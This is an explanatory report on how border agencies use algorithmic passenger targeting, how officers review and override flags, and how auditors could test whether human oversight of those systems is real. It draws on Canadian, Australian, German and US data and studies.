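Comparing targeted searches with random ones is much harder for rare crimes, since even 1,000 random searches may well find no drugs. For terrorism, no feasible number of random searches would produce a useful figure. An agency that targets terrorists can test whether its reviewers catch factual errors, but it has no practical way to measure whether its rules outperform chance.

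NSIRA suggests that comparing the CBSA's programme with similar ones in allied countries could also help. This is a weaker test because another country will have different travellers and probably a different definition of a result.

### A test on one flight to Sydney

The best way to compare selection methods is to search everyone and work out what each method would have found. Australian officials searched everyone arriving on one flight number at Sydney's Kingsford Smith Airport from 18 June to 20 August 2015. Lane, Gao and colleagues (2017) used the results to compare statistical models with officers' judgement in *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers*.

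The officials were looking for undeclared items that could carry pests or disease, such as fruit or uncooked meat. They X-rayed the luggage, opened it, or both. Of 3,361 passengers, about 218 (6.5 per cent) were carrying something they should have declared. Normally, staff recorded a passenger's details only when they found such an item. By searching a whole flight, the researchers could record whether each passenger had one.

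The researchers had no booking data. They used age and sex, which an officer can judge by looking, and four facts from the card that passengers fill in on arrival: citizenship, occupation, reason for the visit, and whether the passenger had declared anything.

The researchers split the records into ten parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every part had served as the test. They then did the whole exercise ten times with new splits. In each test, the model ranked the passengers by risk and the researchers treated those at the top as searched, which amounts to a capacity-based threshold.

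The researchers measured success by efficiency, their name for lift. Efficiency is the share of offenders caught divided by the share of passengers searched. Officers who search 10 per cent of passengers with an efficiency of 1.3 will therefore catch 13 per cent of the offenders.

An earlier survey put the officers' own efficiency at 1.3, meaning they were only 30 per cent better than chance. The best models were up to 50 per cent more efficient than the officers, or nearly twice as good as chance. The table shows the results this would give on the Sydney flight if officers searched one passenger in ten and the models achieved the full 50 per cent improvement.

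| Method | Efficiency | Passengers searched | Offenders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1 | 336 | 22 |
| Officers' judgement | 1.3 | 336 | 28 |
| Best model | 1.95 | 336 | 43 |

The models beat the officers at every realistic search rate, up to half of all passengers. A model that used only age and sex did so at search rates up to about 30 per cent. Age, occupation and reason for travel were the most useful predictors, while citizenship and sex were much less useful. Declaring an item was a poor guide to whether a passenger was otherwise honest, which supported inspectors' long-held suspicion that people who declare one item may be hiding another.

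An ordinary logistic regression did about as well as most of the machine learning models. Two of the seven models, a random forest and a specially adapted boosting model, estimated probabilities too poorly to be safe to use with a cost-based threshold, and the researchers dropped them.

The comparison with officers is the weakest part of the study. The figure of 1.3 came from different passengers, among whom violations were more common. Lane and colleagues had to assume that officers would have done equally well on the Sydney flight, because nobody asked officers to choose passengers from that flight before the searches began. The study also treated the model and the officers as alternatives. In practice, an officer would see the model's choice and could add passengers it missed, such as one who sweats when asked about food. This combination might do better or worse than the model alone.

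### From fruit to drugs

The design would work for crime, because searching everyone gives an agency both unbiased labels and a baseline. The 50 per cent gain is much less likely to carry over.

Smugglers are rarer than people with undeclared fruit. If one passenger in 1,000 is carrying drugs, an agency would have to search about 218,000 people to find as many offenders as the Australians had. At the rate of the Sydney exercise, searching that many people on one flight would take more than 11 years. An agency could spread the searches over many flights, but it would still have to search the same number of people, nearly all of them innocent.

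Officers are also more likely to find an apple in a suitcase than heroin that a courier has swallowed. Three of the five drug cases on CBP's list of successes involved drugs on or inside the traveller's body, which a luggage X-ray would have missed. A census that relied on bag searches would record such couriers as innocent, and a model trained on those records would fail to flag similar travellers.

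The greatest difference is that drug traffickers can adapt to the searches. Many passengers carrying prohibited meat have probably forgotten about it or never read the rules, and they won't change their occupation to avoid being flagged. A trafficker who notices that late bookings attract searches can book early, and one who sees young men being stopped can recruit a retired woman. The model's advantage would then shrink, and an agency that searched only the people it flagged would not notice.

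Lane and colleagues recommend that officers always search some low-risk passengers too, even when they are looking for fruit. These searches show when a group rated low-risk has become riskier, keep later versions of the model unbiased, and may deter people who expect never to be stopped. All three reasons are stronger when offenders try to look like everyone else.

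## What do officers do when the system flags someone?

A flag passes through several hands before anyone opens a suitcase, and Canada has published the most about what each official may decide.

| Official in Canada | What the official can decide | What limits the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Which traits a scenario contains and how wide each parameter is | A template and a check by another unit |
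| Targeting officer | Whether to drop a match or issue a target | Compulsory database searches, plus a query to the United States in national security cases |
| Frontline officer | Whether to refer someone who has no target | Compulsory referral of anyone who has one |
| Officer in secondary inspection | What to ask and whether to search | A manager's or superintendent's approval for the more intrusive searches |

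### Does a target oblige officers to act?

The CBSA issues a lookout when it has information about a particular person, such as a link to organised crime or people smuggling. According to its *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2023), a lookout can include specific instructions for the officers who examine that person. If a traveller matches a lookout, the officer at the first desk must refer them to secondary inspection.

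A target also seems to require a referral, even though it may rest on only a scenario and a file review. NSIRA describes a target as a notification to refer the passenger and calls the resulting referrals "mandatory". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wrote more cautiously that a target "may result in" questioning or further examination. In older parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, an official said that a passenger unit at Toronto's Pearson airport read the national centre's advice and then either met the flight or made sure the first desk referred the person. The unit was choosing how to intercept the passenger, which fits NSIRA's account.

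Some targets still don't lead to an examination, since the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) counts the two separately. Part of the gap may come from targets whose details don't match the traveller's record. These presumably fail, since targeting officers generally leave out a traveller's gender to make a match more likely, according to the CBSA's evaluation. Other passengers may miss the flight.

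A compulsory referral sends Ana to secondary inspection, where officers decide what happens next. They start with questions and move on to further questioning or a search if her answers or behaviour give them a reasonable suspicion. NSIRA says they may search luggage or digital devices where necessary and with a manager's approval. A superintendent must authorise any search that involves removing clothes or examining the body, and medical staff carry out cavity searches while officers watch. If an officer asks Ana who paid for her ticket and accepts her answer, she could leave within minutes.

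Frontline officers have more freedom with travellers who have no target. They can make a "selective" referral whenever they suspect someone needs a closer look. Airport kiosks also print cues on a traveller's receipt, mostly when the declaration answers are inconsistent, but an officer decides whether to act on the cues.

### The analyst's adjustments

An analyst's choice affects every passenger on every flight that the rule covers. *Epistemic fusion* (Glouftsios and Leese, 2022) describes how staff of the EU's Passenger Information Units make such choices. It draws on seven interviews in 2020 and 2021 with 13 people. Nine were from three national units, and the others worked for Europol, the European Commission and a company that develops passenger data systems. Few agencies agreed to interviews, and two of the three units considered themselves among the most advanced in the EU, so other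 units may work more crudely.

The interviews show that some European rules work more like scoring systems than the PNR Directive suggests. As with cargo in ATS, a rule can give points for each trait and flag anyone whose total exceeds a threshold. The points are not probabilities, and nobody has to estimate how many passengers with a given total are smugglers.

Analysts test a rule on old booking data to see how many passengers it would have flagged. If it flags too many, they change the points, add a trait or raise the threshold. One interviewee's rule of thumb was no more than two hits per flight, a limit the analyst sets according to how many passengers airport staff can stop.

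The same interviewee said that when such rules flag people, "in most cases, the hits are good guys". This is almost unavoidable when smugglers are rare. If one passenger in 1,000 is carrying drugs and each flight has 200 passengers, there is on average one smuggler for every five flights. A rule that produced two hits per flight would flag ten people over those five flights, so at least 90 per cent of its hits would be wrong even if it caught every smuggler.

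Analysts also use common sense to narrow a rule. A rule based on a suspicious travel agency may catch elderly customers who prefer to book in person, so an analyst who has information about the traffickers' usual couriers will add it to the rule. Analysts may also discard bookings that are too incomplete to use. One unit had received records in which a "Mr Extra Seat" appeared to be on 70 flights at once, because passengers had booked spare seats under that name. If analysts discard a real passenger's record along with such errors, no later officer will see a flag for that person.

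Analysts don't always change their targeting when results are poor. In the CBSA's evaluation, about 6 per cent of the contraband targets that came from scenarios produced a result. The country of departure with the most targets had a rate of 3 per cent, while another had a rate of 52 per cent but received only 5 per cent of the targets. The evaluators suggested shifting attention to riskier flights. This would help every officer who later acts on the targets, without requiring more searches.

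### What the reviewer sees

For *Decisions at the data border*, Hall (2017) interviewed 25 people who checked automated matches at a European targeting centre, which police, immigration and customs staff ran around the clock. The centre did not allow her to watch them work, so her study shows how they understood their decisions but not how often those decisions were right.

A junior processor received a list of possible watchlist matches and compared each with passport, visa and other records. If the match seemed genuine, a senior colleague checked it before alerting officers at the port. Processors also reviewed people flagged by rules based on passenger name records. They could drop a match or add information to it, but didn't decide whether to detain anyone. One senior processor thought junior staff "shouldn't actually be taking decisions at all".

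The processors were making decisions themselves. One had a passenger called Mohammed Ali, born on 1 January 1990, whose name and birth date matched those of an Afghan on a watchlist. The processor knew that such matches are common, because officials often record 1 January for people who don't know their birthday. The processor also assumed that an Afghan would not want to fly to northern Iraq, and dropped the match. The software lacked the processor's expertise about birthdays, but the assumption about Afghans was a guess, and if it was wrong, a wanted man may have travelled freely.

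Reviewers could also look beyond the match they were checking. One interviewee described checking a cigarette smuggler called Mr Smith, noticing another Mr Smith on the passenger list and finding that his travel history was worse. Another processor felt compelled to find out why someone had flown from São Paulo to Madrid and then to Australia. Software can list the flights, but a person is better at thinking of an innocent reason for them, such as an employer with offices in several countries.

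Canadian targeting officers could see much more than a booking. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada read 90 files on people targeted for national security reasons. Most contained several years of income and employer details from tax records, and about a third contained material from social media or other open sources. The files recorded no attempt to check whether the social media information was accurate. The CBSA stopped noting tax information in May 2017, but the example shows that giving reviewers more data can also give them more that is irrelevant or unreliable.

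### Do people follow the system too readily?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. Selective adherence means following the advice when it fits the officer's expectations, for example about an ethnic group, and ignoring it when it doesn't. An officer with automation bias would send Ana to secondary inspection despite a good explanation for her late booking. An officer who adheres selectively might send a Moroccan passenger there but dismiss an identical flag for Ana.

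Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested both tendencies in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made a decision about schoolteachers after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

| Experiment | Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | Selective adherence? |
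|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whatever its source. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, and the effect might fade as people forget the scandal.

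These results count against the idea that officials trust computers more than experts. Officials may still question flags too little, because people can defer too much to both computers and experts. A colleague has also approved each target before it reaches the frontline officer, so the officer may be deferring to the colleague rather than the software.

The best evidence from real work comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the correct ones. Staff changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it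 was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The hotline staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a case looked more or less serious than its score. A targeting officer can similarly catch an error in the data, for example by checking a passport record when the software has mixed up two passengers. If the data is correct but the rule is bad, the officer has much less evidence of a mistake, because everything in the file may be consistent with the flag.

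Hall's interviews also suggest that border staff don't treat software as infallible. The processors she interviewed saw so many bad matches that one described clicking through them, "select, select, select", because they were obviously wrong. If 97 out of 100 flags are false, an officer who dismisses every one without reading it will be right 97 per cent of the time. Habit may therefore lead officers to clear people too readily, a risk that discussions of automation bias tend to miss.

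### Do officers' overrides improve decisions?

The usual argument for discretion is that officers have information the model lacks. They can hear a traveller's answers, check whether a visa is forged and notice that a supposed businessman can't name his employer. Discretion helps only if officers use this information well enough to make up for the errors they add.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about releasing a defendant before trial. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less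 to striking events.

A more recent paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), analysed a trial that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk assessment tool's recommendations. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the tool or a large language model would have made the decisions worse.

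The two studies involve different algorithms, courts and methods, so they don't necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that whether overrides help or do harm depends on how good the algorithm is and who overrides it. If border officers differ as much as the judges in the first study, an average across the workforce would hide a small group whose overrides are valuable.

Judges are also an imperfect stand-in for border officers because they get different feedback on their decisions. A judge usually learns whether a released defendant failed to return to court. An officer who searches a bag learns the result immediately, but one who lets a smuggler through will probably never find out, and so has less chance to learn from mistakes.

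How well officers can judge a passenger in person depends on the method they use. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) compared two ways of spotting deceptive passengers in a randomised trial at international airports. Agents who looked for suspicious behaviour detected fewer than 5 per cent of the mock passengers sent through with false stories, while agents who asked questions that tested a passenger's account detected 66 per cent. This strongly supports letting officers question passengers rather than rely on signs of nervousness.

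The method would work less well on a courier who really is taking the holiday he describes, because he can talk truthfully about his hotel and job and needs to lie only about his suitcase. Even so, Ana's officer could learn more by asking her about her brother than by watching her hands.

Officers seldom separate demeanour from answers cleanly. Blue Line, a Canadian police magazine, describes an inspector who asked a traveller called Tam whether she had any food in her bags. Tam answered more sharply and quickly than before and seemed nervous. The inspector referred her to secondary inspection, where officers found pork products from China, and she received an $800 penalty. A tribunal decided that the referral had been based on race. A later ruling seems to have gone the other way, judging by the magazine's headline, which states that using experience was not racial profiling. Finding the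 pork doesn't settle whether the referral was based on race, since a badly chosen search can also succeed.

Frontline officers' choices seem less even-handed than those of the targeting centre. The CBSA's evaluation grouped countries by income and compared each group's share of passengers with its share of referrals. The centre's targets for contraband followed passenger numbers more closely than the selective referrals of officers in the arrivals area did. That doesn't prove the officers were wrong, because smuggling may be more common on some routes. However, 227 of the 922 frontline staff in the agency's survey said they had seen a colleague discriminate against a traveller in the previous two years. Some who had not reported it thought colleagues could defend such decisions by pointing to a "multiplicity of risk indicators".

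The evidence therefore supports overriding a flag because of a checkable fact, such as a corrected birth date, a genuine invitation letter or a verifiable answer, but gives little support to overriding one only because of a feeling about someone's manner. In the Australian study of undeclared food, officers' judgement was only 30 per cent better than chance, even though they could see the passengers and the models had no such information.

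### Colours, reasons and paperwork

How a system displays a score can affect how freely officers disagree with it. Until August 2020, the Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green. It dropped the tool after a legal challenge by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group. Colours are quick to read, but they exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. If red starts at 2 per cent, a traveller who scores 2.1 per cent gets the same colour as one who scores 15 per cent, but a different colour from one who scores 1.9 per cent.

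Numerical scores preserve those differences, but officers have to know what the scores mean. The software at Hall's targeting centre rated possible matches from 91 to 100. A processor had learned from experience that 91 was "really not a match" and that even 100 was sometimes wrong. New staff could easily have read 91 as a 91 per cent chance that the passenger was the wanted person.

Giving officers the reason for a flag seems helpful, since an officer who knows that Ana's flag concerns her brother's card can ask about it. A Canadian target includes a narrative of this kind. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that when people received advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were, adding explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. A reason is most useful at the border when the officer can test it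 during the interview, because otherwise it may only make a weak pattern sound convincing.

Paperwork can make it easier for officials to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend action on people already in the immigration system. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the tool's training manuals, and The Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials had to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation, but could accept one by clicking a button, without giving a reason.

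If explaining a disagreement with the system takes three minutes, an official who disagrees 20 times a day loses an hour. Asking for written reasons is still reasonable, because they help managers find both bad overrides and bad recommendations. But the agency would learn just as much about bad recommendations by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where officials agreed. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, the Home Office responded to a later report on its use of AI by saying that AI does not replace human decisions. But officials who make the final decision can still have a strong incentive to accept the recommendation if that takes a single click and disagreeing requires an explanation.

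In Canadian targeting, an officer who issues a target has to write the narrative that goes with it, so acting on a flag from the system takes effort too.

### Who gets the blame?

Targeting officers may be more cautious about dismissing flags than their agency wants, because investigators will want to know why if a dismissed passenger turns out to be a terrorist. When an officer refers an innocent passenger for a search, the usual harm is a missed train, and the passenger may never know that there was a flag.

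Suppose an agency thinks missing a smuggler is 49 times as bad as searching an innocent traveller, which gives a search threshold of 1/50, or 2 per cent. If an officer expects so much trouble over a missed smuggler that her own ratio is 199, her threshold is 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. She will then send a traveller with a 1 per cent chance of smuggling to be searched, although under the agency's threshold she should let that person go.

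Yet fear of blame can't fully explain officers' decisions. Canadian targeting officers dropped more than 99 per cent of national security matches, the cases in which a mistake would have looked worst. A recorded reason for clearing someone may protect an officer who turns out to be wrong. Limited airport staff may also have led officers to pursue fewer matches.

At the targeting centre Hall studied, missing a suspect was bad, but the most serious offence was to identify a match and then process it incorrectly. "If we completely don't notice something, then I think we get away with it," one processor said. Processors therefore have an incentive to follow the procedure for every match on the list and look no further. The processor who checks the second Mr Smith does better work but takes on a case that nobody would have blamed them for missing.

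## How can one tell whether the decisions are automated in practice?

Decisions are automated in practice if officers formally make them but the system's output determines the outcome in nearly every case. An officer's signature approving a flag doesn't show whether the officer considered it carefully or approved it unread. To detect automation, an outsider needs to know what officers would have done without the flag.

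The share of flags that officers follow doesn't show whether the decisions are automated in practice. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial release, 70 per cent of the time. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts a randomised trial which found that giving judges this tool had little effect on their decisions. The judges would presumably have decided most of those cases the same way without it.

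Two hypothetical ports each receive 100,000 travellers, as in the earlier example, and use the 5 per cent threshold, so each flags 500 travellers, including 43 violators. Officers search 475 of the flagged travellers in port A and 200 in port B. Decisions seem automated in port A but not in port B, though this needs testing.

### A jump at the threshold

A traveller who scores 5.1 per cent is hardly riskier than one who scores 4.9 per cent, but the system flags only the first. If officers search people just above the threshold far more often than people just below it, the flag is the likely reason.

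Statisticians call this comparison regression discontinuity. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, illustrate it with a study of whether a scan that uses contrast dye harms the kidneys. The study compared patients whose blood test results fell just above and just below the cutoff for the scan. These patients should otherwise be alike, so a sudden difference in kidney function at the cutoff would suggest that the scan caused it.

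Suppose each port has 100 travellers just below the 5 per cent threshold and 100 just above it.

| | Searched, just below | Searched, just above | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port A | 2 | 94 | 92 points |
| Port B | 2 | 31 | 29 points |

In port A, the flag determines the outcome of almost every borderline case. In port B, it makes a search much more likely, but officers still decline to search most of the time. With so few travellers, the true increase in port B's search rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 38 percentage points, so an auditor would want more than one day's data.

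The auditor needs the scores of people the system didn't flag, which an agency may not keep. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that recording past scores can require extra data collection. A targeting rule has no score, but the auditor can compare travellers on either side of one of its cutoffs. In the invented Toronto scenario, the rule flags people who stay five days but not those who stay six, so the auditor could compare these two groups among travellers who match every other trait in the rule. This test is rougher, because five-day trips may include more business travellers than six-day trips.

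A natural experiment in Kentucky shows how recommendations can affect officials' decisions. According to *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023), bail judges there already saw risk scores, and in June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only for cases that scored below a sharp cutoff. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for certain decisions. A border officer might likewise find a search easier to defend if the system had suggested it.

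The jump can mislead an auditor when scores change over time. Ana's score might rise when her friend Rui changes his return flight, and again after an officer adds a note to her file. If the agency keeps only her highest score, the flag may have helped raise it. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines this problem in hospitals, where staff measure a patient's risk many times and an alert can affect later scores. An auditor could reduce the problem by using each traveller's score at a fixed time, such as 24 hours before departure.

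A small jump in the search rate at the threshold doesn't prove that officers decide independently of the score, either. If they can see the scores, they might search 20 per cent of people who score 3 per cent, 40 per cent of those who score 5 per cent and 60 per cent of those who score 7 per cent. The search rate would then rise smoothly through the threshold, even though officers based every decision on the score.

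The auditor also has to trace each flag through every stage. In Canada, referral is compulsory once a targeting officer issues a target, so a test at the airport alone would make the process look automatic. But before that stage, targeting officers had dropped more than 99 per cent of national security matches.

### Do overrides carry information?

If port B's officers chose 200 of the 500 flagged travellers at random, they would find about 17 violators. Their discretion adds information if they find 30, but only reduces the number of travellers searched if they find 17.

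The table compares these outcomes using the net benefit from the threshold example, with a find worth 19 wasted searches. It assumes that port A's officers choose at random which 25 people to release.

| | Searched | Violators found | Hit rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port A | 475 | 41 | 8.6% | 345 |
| Port B, informed choice | 200 | 30 | 15% | 400 |
| Port B, random choice | 200 | 17 | 8.5% | 140 |

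Informed officers in port B do slightly better than port A, even though they let 13 violators go, because they spare many innocent people a search. Officers who choose at random do much worse than colleagues who follow the flags.

Chance could produce anywhere from about 11 to 23 finds, but is very unlikely to produce 30. However, officers who can see the scores might simply search the travellers with the highest ones. If they searched all 100 people who score 10 per cent or more, and 100 of the other flagged travellers at random, they would find about 22 violators without any insight of their own. Their results should therefore be compared with at least 22 finds, not 17.

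*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) develops a statistical test of whether experts have information that no algorithm could extract from the data it receives. It applies the test to emergency doctors treating patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, for whom hospitals have a common risk score. At the border, an auditor could look for pairs of flagged travellers with almost identical files, where officers had chosen to search one and release the other. If another team searched both, and the travellers chosen for search were in violation more often than those chosen for release, the officers must have noticed something outside the file.

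The main obstacle is again the dropped flags, since port B would have no results for the 300 people it released. Angelova and colleagues had to develop special methods for a similar gap in their study of bail judges, but a border agency can search a random sample of the people its officers would have released. At port B, searching 30 of them a day for ten days should turn up about 13 violators if the officers choose well and about 26 if they choose at random.

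Port A would need a longer audit because its officers override only 25 flags a day. Even if they chose those flags at random, the 25 would include no violators on about one day in ten. An auditor who visited on such a day might conclude that the officers were good at choosing which flags to override.

Officers also override the system when they search someone it didn't flag. The 99,500 unflagged travellers include 157 violators, or about 0.16 per cent. If officers searched 100 of them and found three violators, their hit rate would be 3 per cent, about 19 times the average for that group. That would be good evidence of skill, even though 97 of the searches would have found nothing.

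Indirect results, such as finding undeclared cheese in a search for drugs, don't show that the officer's suspicion was right. An auditor may struggle to separate them from direct results because, according to NSIRA, the suspected offence can change between the first selection of a passenger and the final target.

### How much time does each flag get?

Suppose five reviewers work eight hours each, which gives them 2,400 minutes a day.

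| Threshold | Flags | Minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 24 |
| 5% | 500 | 4.8 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1.2 |

A reviewer with 24 minutes can search several databases and ask a colleague abroad about an odd itinerary, but a reviewer with 1.2 minutes can check little more than a name and a birth date.

Reviewers with 2,000 flags may therefore rubber-stamp them, referring nearly all the travellers for a search, or they may refer only those who seem worst at a glance. In the latter case, reviewers each apply a second, unrecorded threshold, which may differ between them. The official threshold is 2 per cent, but a traveller who scores 3 per cent might have almost no chance of being searched under one reviewer and a good chance under another.

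A high threshold causes a different problem. Reviewers have time to think, but they are more inclined to defer to each flag because flags are rarer and more often correct. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people have less reason to stay alert as an algorithm improves, so they can do worse with a very good one than with a weaker one. He had 181 recruiters review 44 résumés with AI advice of varying quality, and found that better advice could make them less attentive. Reviewers still need to be alert at the 10 per cent threshold, because 85 of the 100 flagged travellers are innocent.

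Different thresholds also complicate comparisons between ports. In a simulation of judges using a risk tool, *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) found that a lower threshold flagged more people and reduced the tool's measured effect on decisions. This result depends on the paper's assumptions about how judges respond to flags. But if border officers respond in the same way, those at one port could appear more independent of the system merely because it flags more people there.

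Germany publishes enough data to estimate roughly how long staff actually spend reviewing cases. According to the government's answer to parliament, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), the system generated 242,427 cases from database matches and 4,615 from "patterns", the German term for targeting rules. Staff reviewed all of them and passed on 100,406, or about 41 per cent.

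The German unit had 100 staff. If all of them did nothing but review cases for 220 eight-hour days a year, each would handle about 11 cases a day and could spend roughly 43 minutes on each. The actual time per case must be shorter, since the unit also received 7,120 requests to search old records. Still, these figures do not suggest that reviewers have only seconds per case, and the unit drops 59 per cent of cases, so it is not approving everything automatically.

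But most of these cases were database matches, which a reviewer can often settle by checking a passport number. The government didn't say how many of the 4,615 pattern cases the staff forwarded and how many they dropped.

More review time helps only if the reviewer has useful information to read. A reviewer who sees only the booking that triggered the flag can confirm that the software read it correctly, but an extra ten minutes after that will add little. An auditor should therefore find out which databases each reviewer opened and for how long.

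Review times can mislead in both directions. One reviewer may leave a file open over lunch, while another may need only five seconds to see that "Mr Extra Seat" is not a person. A better check is to add invented passengers to the queue, some with a plain reason for dismissal in their files, and count how many of those the reviewers dismiss. No real traveller is searched if a reviewer misses one. The wrong scores at the Allegheny County hotline accidentally provided a similar test.

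### The travellers nobody reviews

At both ports, most violators are among the 99,500 people the system did not flag. Reviewing each of their files for one minute would take 1,658 hours, a full day's work for about 207 officers. Clearance may be the most automated decision, because no agency is likely to do that review and so usually no one reads a booking when the computer finds no match.

An officer at the first desk can still stop an unflagged traveller, so the decisions aren't completely automated. But in Canada that officer can't see the booking, and travellers who use a kiosk may have little contact with an officer. An auditor should count how many unflagged travellers officers refer on their own initiative, and check whether any of those referrals are random.

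From 1995, the US Customs Service ran a programme called COMPEX to measure what its targeting missed. By fiscal year 1997, the programme covered 20 airports, each with about a million passengers a year. Inspectors searched some travellers at random, and Customs used the results to estimate the total number of violations. It then compared that total with the number its targeted searches had found, according to the Government Accountability Office's review *Random Inspection Programs*.

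In port A, the calculation would be:

share caught = violators found by targeting / (violation rate in random searches × all travellers)

If the random searches showed the true rate of 0.2 per cent, the share would be 41 / (0.002 × 100,000), or about 20 per cent. But a precise estimate requires many random searches. A thousand would find about two violators on average, and could easily find none or five. With 50,000 searches, or 137 a day for a year, the agency would find about 100 violators and could place the share between roughly 17 and 25 per cent.

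The searches also have to be random and thorough. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) reports that inspectors did not always follow the rules for choosing travellers or search them as thoroughly as the programme required. Careless random searches miss violations, which makes the agency's targeting seem better than it is.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) still makes a similar estimate for cars, and a later GAO review includes its figures for how many private vehicles at land borders carry law-abiding passengers. GAO also asked CBP to set a new target for the share of serious violators it intercepts in those vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *GAO critical of “outdated” inspection practices at U.S. ports*. Calculating that share requires an estimate of the violators who got through, so CBP accepts the principle of estimating them and could publish the same figure for air passengers.

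### Is high agreement a bad sign?

An agency could defend port A, with some justification, by saying that its officers agree with the system because the system is good. If the agency has decided that a 5 per cent chance justifies a search, an officer who learns nothing new about a flagged traveller should search that traveller. Officers could therefore be right to follow 95 per cent of the flags, even though more than 90 per cent of the people they search are innocent. The invented passengers would show whether those officers still notice a good reason not to search.

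Low agreement can be just as hard to interpret. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* summarises research which found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores but were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. The judges also used the scores less over time, and the tool did not bring the public safety gains its designers expected. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) points out that following the tool would have meant longer sentences for young people, so the judges' discretion reduced its potential harm. But the judges varied widely in whether and how they used it, so a defendant's sentence could depend partly on which judge heard the case.

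Port B's managers could check for this problem by having two officers review the same files separately. If the officers often disagree, whether a traveller is searched depends on which officer happens to review the file. If they agree, they may share useful knowledge or a prejudice, and only search results can show which.

Many policies allow a government to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that most research finds people unable to correct an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility reliably. He concludes that requiring oversight creates a false sense of security, which makes flawed tools easier to adopt. It also reduces the accountability of the vendors who build these tools and the policymakers who choose them.

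American rules required extra safeguards for AI that was a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights. According to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) often seemed to treat a tool as outside that category if a human reviewed its output. One example was a Customs and Border Protection system that detects people, animals and vehicles near the border. DHS exempted it because an agent looks at the result, although the system is meant to help agents find and detain people. Human review was therefore used as a reason to require fewer safeguards, without evidence that the review worked.

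Defenders of oversight can point to cases where people and algorithms did well together. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field trial in child protection in which workers could choose whether to consult a risk score. Access to the tool reduced racial disparities in harm among children with low scores. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, the overrides of one in ten bail judges improved on the algorithm.

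Data can be wrong and some cases are unusual, which *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives as another reason to keep the power to override. If Ana's file contains another woman's conviction, someone must be able to correct it before officers search her bags. People may also consider a human decision more legitimate, even if it is no more accurate.

These replies show that oversight can work, but Green's criticism of the policies still holds. We can infer little about a reviewer with 1.2 minutes per file from the success of ten per cent of bail judges, so an agency that cites human review as a safeguard should have to show that its own reviewers catch errors.

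### What agencies publish and what an auditor should request

No agency discussed so far has published enough information to apply all four tests to its decisions about air passengers. The most useful figures come from different countries.

| Question | Useful official data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Does the search rate jump at the threshold? | Canadian tables of targets issued and examined, with the numbers blacked out | Search rates for travellers who narrowly missed a flag |
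| Do overrides carry information? | Canadian results for targets | Results for flags that officers dropped |
| How much time and material do reviewers have? | German figures for flags and staff | Time per flag and databases opened |
| Does anyone check unflagged travellers? | American estimates for private cars | Random search results for air passengers |

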